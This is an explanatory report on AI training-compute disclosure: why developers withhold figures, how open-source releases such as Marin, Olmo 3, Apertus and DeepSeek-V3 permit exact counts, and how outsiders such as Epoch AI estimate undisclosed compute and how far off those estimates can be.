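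OpenAI also argued in the GPT-4 report that accurate predictions of future capabilities are important for safety. It had used smaller models to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a subset of HumanEval, a programming test. Outsiders can use the report to reason about a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, but without an absolute figure they can't tell how many chips such a model would take or when a company might be able to build it.

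By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were citing safety as a reason to publish more. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss curve to support shared limits on development, and McCandlish released his statement about compute because he thought it mattered for regulation. OpenAI has not strictly reversed its 2023 position, because loss is different from training compute. Its earlier plan to share details with selected experts would have met most of the safety concern without making the figure public, as would confidential reporting to a regulator. The safety argument therefore supports restricted access better than complete secrecy.

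### Motives that outsiders infer

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive advantage, intellectual property, and legal or reputational risks, including copyright claims, among companies' possible reasons for withholding details about their models. The paper gives these reasons as background to a survey about transparency. It does not test them or refer to training compute in particular. The motives below are inferences, and some fit the evidence better than others.

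Legal thresholds may make some companies more cautious about disclosing training compute, but they did not start the secrecy. OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the figure in the spring of 2023, before the US executive order of that October and the EU's AI Act of 2024 had set any threshold. A developer that publishes a figure above a threshold removes any doubt about its legal duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so many developers could have an interest in staying vague. But Meta published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B that placed the model above the EU's threshold, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws to 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. Keeping the figure from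 the public also doesn't free a developer from a duty to report to a regulator.

**Copyright.** A published compute figure gives a rough idea of the number of training tokens, which might interest authors suing a developer. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But a token count is poor evidence of infringement because it doesn't identify any book or website, and a court can order a developer to hand over far more specific records. A Californian law, AB 2013, already requires developers to publish the sources of their datasets, summary statistics about them, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). Meta published Llama 3.1's token count while authors were suing it over training data. Copyright is a much more convincing reason for hiding the sources of data than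 for hiding training compute.

**Energy use.** Publishing training compute makes a developer's energy use easier to estimate, especially if the developer also publishes hardware figures. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta listed for Llama 3.1 405B come to up to about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A company that expects criticism over its electricity use might withhold compute figures for this reason. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing compute, energy and emissions at the same time, which could reflect this concern but could equally reflect a general decision to publish less. No developer appears to have given energy as a reason for withholding training compute.

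A company that asks investors to pay for enormous numbers of chips may not want to reveal that its best models took relatively little compute to train. This concern may affect other companies, but it did not stop Anthropic, which had more reason than most to worry. Downing's article describes about $800 billion in chip contracts, yet five weeks later, just after filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had taken. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

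**Developers have no agreed way to count training compute.** According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use large amounts of compute to generate synthetic data, to train reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), and for distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Regulators' counting rules often leave these uses out. A company that gives a low figure may therefore be accused of hiding part of the work, while one that counts everything looks wasteful beside its rivals. Anthropic's statement raised this problem immediately, and the company had to clarify that its figures included post-training. That one clarification was enough, and developers could also publish a range and list what it covers. The lack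 of a standard is therefore a better explanation for imprecise figures than for publishing none.

### Why silence persists

Economic theory suggests that this secrecy should be unstable. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers with favourable information will disclose it, and that buyers will then infer that sellers who stay silent have less favourable information. Economists call this process "unravelling".

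Suppose ten sellers have products ranging in quality from 1 to 10, and each can prove its quality to buyers at no cost. If nobody does, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so the sellers at 6 and above gain by disclosing. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are between 1 and 5, and expect a quality of 3. The sellers at 4 and 5 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers expectations again. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

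Developers certainly know roughly how much compute they used, so the theory's assumption about informed sellers holds. Several of its other assumptions fail.

Developers may keep the figure secret partly because people disagree about which figures are good. High training compute can suggest a powerful model and a company with the money to build more, or it can suggest waste. In a comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a reader wrote that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A low figure can suggest either a weak developer or an efficient one. Benchmark scores help readers tell these apart, but a low figure may still please investors who care about costs and disappoint those who believe that success depends on scale.

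Disclosure also harms the seller. If the harm to each of the ten sellers equals a loss of two points of quality, the process stops halfway. Sellers at 6 and above still disclose, but those at 5 and below gain nothing by it. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is the worst one. For AI developers, the harm comes from what rivals learn, and it is probably greatest for the most efficient companies, which would otherwise gain the most from publishing.

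Readers would also have trouble checking the figure. Shen and colleagues find that even basic claims about a training dataset are extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone, and the same is true of training compute. A developer could leave a stage of training out of the figure without making a false statement. Readers who know this will give less credit for an impressive number, so developers have less reason to publish one.

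Finally, most customers have no reason to think less of a company for keeping the figure secret, because they can test a model and compare its price without knowing how much compute went into it. Smith and colleagues asked 400 users, AI builders and policymakers about 13 kinds of transparency, including privacy policies, independent audits and information about training data, but not training compute. The team took its list mainly from earlier research, so the omission suggests that few people have been asking for the figure on customers' behalf. It doesn't prove that customers themselves are indifferent.

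When more of the conditions hold, one developer's disclosure can prompt another's, as happened with pretraining loss. Lower loss is plainly better, and researchers and policy specialists were paying attention. After OpenAI published its curve, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same, and METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped that other companies would follow. Anthropic published its own within two weeks, which Kaplan described as "responding in kind".

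Anthropic's statement about compute also fits the theory to some extent, because the company believed its figures would show unusual efficiency. But the statement gave only an upper limit for "most" of the year's models and did not name them. Nesov pointed out that the strongest ones could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor that discloses nothing therefore does not look much worse by comparison. Wan and colleagues found that the largest American developers seem keen to avoid the lowest transparency scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. The researchers do not expect market forces to change this for many of the most opaque topics.

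## Why can open-source developers give exact counts?

An open-source release contains both inputs to the formula 6 × N × D. The number of parameters (N) is in the model's files, and the number of training tokens (D) is in the data and the training settings. With the code and logs, anyone can repeat the calculation. A developer that releases only the parameters can still state its token count in a report, and many do, but readers have to trust that count. In both cases, the compute figure usually covers only the final training run, and often only the pretraining part.

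### Where the two numbers come from

A downloadable model is a set of files that hold its parameters. In safetensors, a common format, each file begins with a list of the tables of numbers inside it and their dimensions. Anyone can get the parameter count by multiplying each table's dimensions and adding the results, without running the model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but this information was available for only 23.6% of them. They estimated most of the others from file size, which raised coverage to 98%. These estimates are less exact. A parameter takes two bytes in 16-bit format but only half a byte in a heavily compressed copy, so a 16-gigabyte file could hold 8 billion parameters or 32 billion.

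A mixture-of-experts model needs one more step, because only the active parameters count toward training compute. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) adds up DeepSeek-V3's parameters layer by layer from the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. Most layers have 257 experts, which total 11.3 billion parameters, plus 187 million for attention. The whole model has 671 billion, which matches DeepSeek's own total.

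Each token passes through only nine of the 257 experts in a layer. The parts that a token uses contain 36.6 billion parameters, or 37.6 billion with the input embedding, a lookup table that turns tokens into numbers and takes almost no arithmetic. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters.

Readers can usually check a token count without downloading the data, by multiplying the tokens per training step by the number of steps. Marin, an open-source project with roots at Stanford University, published both numbers in a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. In the final phase, each step covered 8,192 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 33.6 million tokens, so the 32,000 steps covered 1.074 trillion. In the first phase, 2,510 of the 80,000 steps covered fewer tokens because Marin had fewer chips for a while. Adding up the published schedule for that phase still gives 2.679 trillion tokens,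 exactly the total that Marin states. The middle phase added 2.684 trillion, which brings the released model's total to 6.437 trillion tokens, and the formula gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Marin's model card links to the training code and logs, so readers can also correct for some of what the formula leaves out. The model has 64 layers and is 5,120 numbers wide, so for passages of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 4%, bringing the total to roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Working from the hardware would be much harder, because an outsider would need the hours and utilisation for each arrangement of chips. Marin started on four groups of Google's TPU v5p chips, dropped to three, and finished on the older TPU v4.

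### Olmo 3 and Apertus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released a similarly complete record of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the exact mix of tokens for each stage of training, the larger pools of text the mix was drawn from, copies of the model from intermediate stages, the code and the training logs.

Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens. For midtraining, it trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merged them into one model. A final stage on long documents used another 100 billion. Both midtraining runs contributed to the finished model, so both count toward the total of 5.8 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

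Chip-hours give a less reliable count than the formula, even with records as detailed as Ai2's. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 chip-hours. At the reported utilisation of 41%, that is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining alone, about a third more than the formula gives. Lost time explains most of the gap. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens would take only 779,000 chip-hours, so about a fifth of the 977,000 went to crashes, restarts and slower running. The attention computation, which the formula omits but the utilisation figure probably includes, could account for the rest.

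Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public institutions, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The 7% difference is about what attention and other operations omitted from the formula would add.

The hardware figures for Apertus vary with what they include, even though the number of operations needed to train the model stays the same. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and the time lost to early performance problems. The developers estimate that training the model again, with realistic overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours.

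A newer version, released in October 2026, also accepts images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that they converted both into tokens before training, so the model processes them exactly as it processes text and the formula still works. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion additional tokens, which adds 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Many other models handle images with a separate network that runs during training, and its operations would have to be counted separately. The Apertus team again released the parameters, intermediate copies of the model, training code and a list of every dataset with its version.

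Open-source researchers also need compute figures for their own work. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a series of models that Marin trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Marin used the smaller models to predict the loss of the largest to within 0.2%, with 300 times less compute than the largest run took. Delphi's figures still depend slightly on the method of counting. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, 10% below the stated budget.

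### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek released V3's parameters but not its training data. Readers can check the parameter count themselves but have to take the token count from the technical report, in which DeepSeek (2024) gives 14.8 trillion. With 37 billion active parameters, the compute for pretraining is:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on the H800. Nvidia made this version of the H100 for sale in China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The most the chips could have done in that time is:

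(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of 35%, within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation would be about 17% if measured against the higher 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek's published token count and chip-hours provide a partial check on each other. If pretraining had taken half the reported chip-hours, utilisation would have been 69%, which would be extraordinary for a run of this size. If it had taken twice the reported chip-hours, utilisation would have been 17%, low enough to suggest serious inefficiency or a lot of unreported work. The check would not detect a misstatement if DeepSeek had overstated or understated both figures by the same proportion.

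The other numbers in the report are consistent with these. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That would take 54 days on its 2,048 chips, which fits its statement that pretraining took less than two months. The exact match suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from an average rate rather than from a log of every hour, so the total may not include all the lost time. DeepSeek does say that it never had to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat part of the training.

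Adapting the model to long texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. Together they add less than 5% to the chip-hours. At the same utilisation, the total for all three stages would be about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What an "exact" figure leaves out

Leaving out discarded training can affect a count much more than the approximations in the formula. Marin's total of 6.437 trillion tokens covers only the training that led to the released model. Training became unstable after 80,000 steps, and Marin spent about 20 billion tokens on attempted repairs that it later discarded. It discarded far more near the end, when it reran the whole final phase with different data. The first version had accidentally included questions from GSM8k, a mathematics test that Marin was using to evaluate the model, and its data was poorly shuffled.

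Marin's abandoned attempt trained on 1.074 trillion tokens and used about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Including it would raise Marin's total by 17%. Outsiders can make this correction only because Marin described its mistakes in detail. A company that published only its final total could leave out a failed run this large without anyone noticing.

**Experiments and post-training.** Ettinger and colleagues argue that pretraining hours alone understate what a model costs to develop. When Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on example answers, it tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step changes the parameters) at the same time. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 chip-hours. Testing also took a larger share of Ai2's compute during post-training than during pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers.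 The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to technical problems. Ai2 later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1, which added 113,000 chip-hours, more than a tenth of the pretraining total.

The 5.8 trillion tokens include none of this. Ai2 also worked out its training recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and its 56-day timeline for the 32-billion-parameter model leaves out those experiments. DeepSeek likewise excludes its earlier research and trial runs from V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. Either omitted share could be large, but the published totals don't show its size.

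A compute figure for a new release can also leave out the training of the model it builds on. The additional pretraining of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but the model it started from had already taken 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is therefore about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the figure for the update alone. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one the developer is reporting.

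**Training data from other models.** DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning examples from one of its R1 models, and V3's chip-hours do not include R1's training. Other models generated more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American developer Arcee AI. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a generator with 30 billion active parameters, for example, would need about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to produce 8 trillion tokens. The training-compute formula covers training Trinity on this text but not generating the text, and developers disagree about whether to count the generation.

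An open-source developer's figure is therefore exact only for the work it covers. With a full release, readers can see what that work is and can often add part of what is missing.

### Open weights without a figure

Outsiders can count a model's parameters (N) if they can download them, but the download doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on (D). NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*, a list of articles about the company's hardware, describes Muse Spark Open, a coding model that Meta launched in October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. From those numbers alone, a reader could only work out a range for the training compute. Training on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while 40 trillion would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

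A developer can disclose the number of training tokens without releasing any data. Alibaba keeps the details of Qwen3's training data private but gives the total as 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* used that total to calculate training compute of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 4-billion-parameter version. The same table gives training compute for eleven open models from six developers, all calculated from parameter and token counts.

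Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. That year, open-weight models without such data had more downloads than open-source ones for the first time. Part of the change reflects what people use the site for. Before late 2022, the typical download was a small model for classifying or searching text, and developers of larger models have more to lose by publishing their data. These percentages also don't show how many developers give a token count, since a company can do that and still keep the data private, as Alibaba does.

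Documentation can also get worse from one model to the next. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical paper like the one for Llama 3. The Llama 4 model card lists 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion tokens for the Scout version, so readers can still estimate its pretraining compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But they have much less information about how Meta trained it or what other compute the total should include.

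Open-weight developers differ widely in transparency. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored five companies whose flagship models are open-weight. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential of the five, averaged 30. All five averaged about 50, and the eight companies with proprietary flagship models averaged about 35, slightly higher than DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Five companies are a small sample, and only IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta prepared their own reports, which may account for some of the difference.

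The scores cover many topics besides compute, but the results for compute alone don't follow the type of release either. Only two companies disclosed the compute used for their final training run. IBM's flagship model is open-weight, while Writer's is proprietary. AI21 Labs releases its model weights but did not disclose the figure.

For Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, too, documentation matters more than the licence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 35 billion active parameters out of a trillion. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 30 trillion pretraining tokens for its base model, MAI-Base-1, in his notes. Outsiders can therefore calculate, without downloading anything, that pretraining took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

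| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Where readers can find the token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Data, code, logs and report |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Training settings, logs and retrospective |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Technical report |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Data, code and report |
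| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Lockwood's notes |

Marin also treats openness as a matter of degree. It classifies NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano as open-weight rather than open-source but credits the company with releasing significant details about its training process and data.

Incentives probably explain most of the remaining difference. Ai2 and the Apertus institutions want other researchers to study and repeat their work, which requires a full account of the training. A company may release parameters to attract software developers or to weaken a competitor's position, and neither requires it to disclose how much text it used. It then has much the same reasons for secrecy as a company with a proprietary model, because a rival can learn just as much from the token count. The licence still matters for checking, since outsiders can verify the parameter count of a model they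 can download. But any developer can state the active parameters and training tokens in a sentence or two, whatever the licence.

So far, the most precise public compute counts tend to be for open-source models that fall below the thresholds in current regulation. Including its 2026 update, the larger Apertus model took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about one-thirteenth of the 10²⁶ in American state laws. Larger open-source models may follow. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open training code for large mixture-of-experts models.

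## How do outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute, and how far off are they?

Outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute from parameter and token counts, hardware, costs or, when they have nothing better, the model's performance. The best estimates should be right to within a factor of three, and the weakest could be wrong by a factor of thirty. In December 2026, Anthropic said that public estimates for its models had typically been too high. It gave too little detail for anyone to measure the error, but its statement exposed some weak assumptions.

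The main collection of estimates is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI gives each entry a label that stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | Margin in either direction | Interval for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
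| Speculative | factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests. In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses the terms "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative" instead. The two systems don't always match. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate on its methods page, but labels its GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP low-precision in the list.

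### A developer's own statement

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in the database, but this is rare among the largest models. Of the 33 models on the 2025 list, only Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI, has a compute figure taken directly from the developer's announcement (10²⁵ FLOP). Meta also published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI calculated its own from the number of parameters and training tokens.

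Partial statements are more common, and estimates based on them need further assumptions. Inflection said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand information, would make that 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI assumed that it had taken at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and raised the figure to 10²⁵ FLOP.

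Developers sometimes mention training costs, which outsiders can use to estimate compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company made similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation on Nvidia's H100, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But "a few $10M's" could mean $20 million or $50 million, and a company with a long-term contract may pay much less than $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also used cost for the first Large model from the French developer Mistral, dividing a known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider.

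### Parameters and tokens

When a developer gives the parameters and training tokens but no total, Epoch AI counts the operations and labels the result Confident.

Epoch AI can also estimate compute from a description of the model's design by adding up the operations in each layer. Its example is the original transformer of 2017, on which today's language models build. The layers add up to 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for one token's forward pass, and tripling this accounts for the backward pass. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same description implies 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million reported in the original paper, which suggests that Epoch AI read the design correctly.

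For most leading proprietary models, outsiders know neither number and have to guess the size. One approach starts from the chips that will run the finished model, because its parameters have to fit in their memory. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* reasoned that Anthropic was probably designing Mythos for Google's TPUv7 chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model might have 10 trillion parameters in total and perhaps 800 billion active.

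The step from total to active parameters is especially uncertain. The commenter assumed that about one parameter in eight would be active, as in GPT-4, and then lowered the result somewhat. Another user asked why the ratio should be that high, since the open-weight model Kimi K2 activates only about one in thirty. At that ratio, Mythos would have about 330 billion active parameters. With the same number of tokens per active parameter, its training compute would be roughly a sixth of the estimate for 800 billion active parameters, because a smaller model would also train on fewer tokens. Sparser models tend to need more tokens per active parameter, which would make the difference smaller.

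### Hardware and time

A calculation from the hardware is as good as a count of operations if the developer publishes every input, including the number format. More often, outsiders have to fill gaps, for instance by assuming that Google used whichever generation of its own chips was current that year.

MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model on a single V100 chip for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that the missing information could change its estimate of training compute by a factor of four, which lowers the estimate's confidence rating from Confident to Likely. A missing utilisation figure adds less uncertainty if utilisation is within the usual range of 30–50%. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is far less certain because both the hardware and the training time come from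 second-hand reports.

Even an outsider with good information may not be able to tell whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose a company trained a model on 50,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, they would perform:

50,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Real runs are slower than the hardware's peak speed. If utilisation was between 15% and 35%, the training compute was between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation was above 26%.

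That example treats the number of chips and the training time as known. If the outsider knew only that the company used 40,000 to 60,000 chips for 75 to 105 days, the range would widen to between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could double those figures. The outsider would also need to know whether the company used all the chips for one model the whole time, because large clusters often run experiments and serve customers as well.

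Hardware does give a fairly firm upper limit. If the chip count, training time and number format are right, the company in the example cannot have used more than 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on that cluster.

### Inference from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing about training, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, it plots the scores of models whose training compute is known against that compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to these points, because scores start near zero, climb, and level off as they approach 100%. It then uses the curve to find how much compute a typical model would need to match the score of the model with undisclosed compute. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

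To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared its estimates for the omitted models with the true figures. For the last three rows below, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
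| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Across all its tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is quite good for a method that needs no information about training. But Epoch AI could only test it on models whose compute was known, and most of those come from developers that publish a lot. The method may be less accurate for companies that keep both their compute and their training techniques secret.

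#### Why efficient companies seem to use more compute

A benchmark score depends on how much compute a developer used and how efficiently the developer used it. A curve relating scores to compute can't separate the two, so it overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient developers.

If a company gets three times as much out of each operation as the developers of the reference models do, a model it trains with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP will score as well as a reference model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The curve will therefore give an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is three times too high and wrongly places the model above a 10²⁶ threshold. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high. If a company is less efficient than the reference developers, the estimate will be too low.

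The same problem arises over time, even if every company is equally efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, last year's curve will overestimate the compute used for this year's models by a factor of three. Epoch AI tried to limit this by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate the compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmarks because the model came out later than the others, so the result would probably be too high.

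Epoch AI also does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so some of their performance comes from compute used at that stage rather than in training. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method no longer covers the models outsiders most want to know about.

These estimates also cannot show how much of AI progress comes from compute, because the method assumes a relationship between compute and performance. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude them from any study of that relationship.

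#### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

Two reasonable methods give very different estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores. A commenter on *how to update if pre training is dead*, another LessWrong post, assumed that OpenAI pretrained the model for three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers.

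The lower hardware figure is nearly five times the benchmark figure, and a threshold of 10²⁶ falls between them. OpenAI has not said which is closer. The commenter may have assumed too many chips or too long a run, or GPT-4.5 may have performed poorly for its compute, which would make the benchmark figure too low.

### Models with no estimate

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, describes gaps in Our World in Data's charts of training compute, which use Epoch AI's figures. About half of the models have no estimate, and most of those are frontier models. None of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. She warns that estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. That matches Epoch AI's margin for estimates it labels Speculative, so it applies to the least certain entries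 rather than the typical one.

In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) already listed 86 models that might exceed 10²³ FLOP but had no confirmed training details, alongside 81 models above that level. The search covered leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. The counts exclude any models that companies trained but never announced, and the number of those was unknown.

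By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models as above 10²⁵ FLOP, but gave no figure for eight of them, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed another 22 that were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but might have exceeded it. Video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI relied on people's preferences. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora to Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI had more chips, so Epoch AI judged that Sora had probably taken more.

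### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Kaplan and McCandlish added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, the models below that figure include some that had advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less.

The limit includes post-training, as McCandlish confirmed in a reply that backslashN cites, so it is stronger than a limit on pretraining alone. A difference between what the limit and Epoch AI's database count is also less likely to explain the gap, because the database records fine-tuning separately from its main compute figure.

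Anthropic did not give a total for any model, or say whose estimates were too high or by how much. "Most" could include many small models, though not only those, since the company mentioned frontier models. It also did not explain how it counts. If it continued training an older model and released the result under a new name, for example, the figure might cover only the additional training.

The best-known estimates for named Claude models mostly do not conflict with the statement:

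| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from comments on cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, by comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, by comparison with earlier models |
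| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10²⁶ | Vladimir Nesov, before the statement |
| Claude Opus 4 series | about 7 × 10²⁵ | Vladimir Nesov, after the statement |

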